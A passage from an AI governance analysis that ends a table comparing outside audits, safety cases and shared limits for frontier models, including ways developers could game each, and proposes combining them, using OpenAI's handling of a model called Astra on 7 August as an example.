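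| Outside audit or evaluation | An outsider assigns the label or checks the developer's | Whatever the law or agreement specifies, such as disclosure or correction | A conclusion, possibly with redacted evidence | Choose a friendly auditor, limit access or narrow the question |
| Safety case | Staff write the argument and senior managers approve it | Permission to train or deploy under stated conditions | The argument or a summary, if the developer publishes it | Choose favourable assumptions or leave out a path to harm |
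| Shared limit | Each developer, or a common testing body | A stop until developers meet a safety milestone | A score that people can compare, if the method is common | Change the tokenizer or test data, or improve the model after pretraining |

A regulator could combine these designs. When a model reached an alert threshold, its developer would have to write a safety case, and an embedded evaluator would check the case before training continued. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was Critical, this rule would have required the company to write a safety case immediately, before it settled the label. Someone outside OpenAI could also have judged whether the safeguards were sufficient. But the evaluator would have needed the authority to stop the run, or at least to publish an objection.
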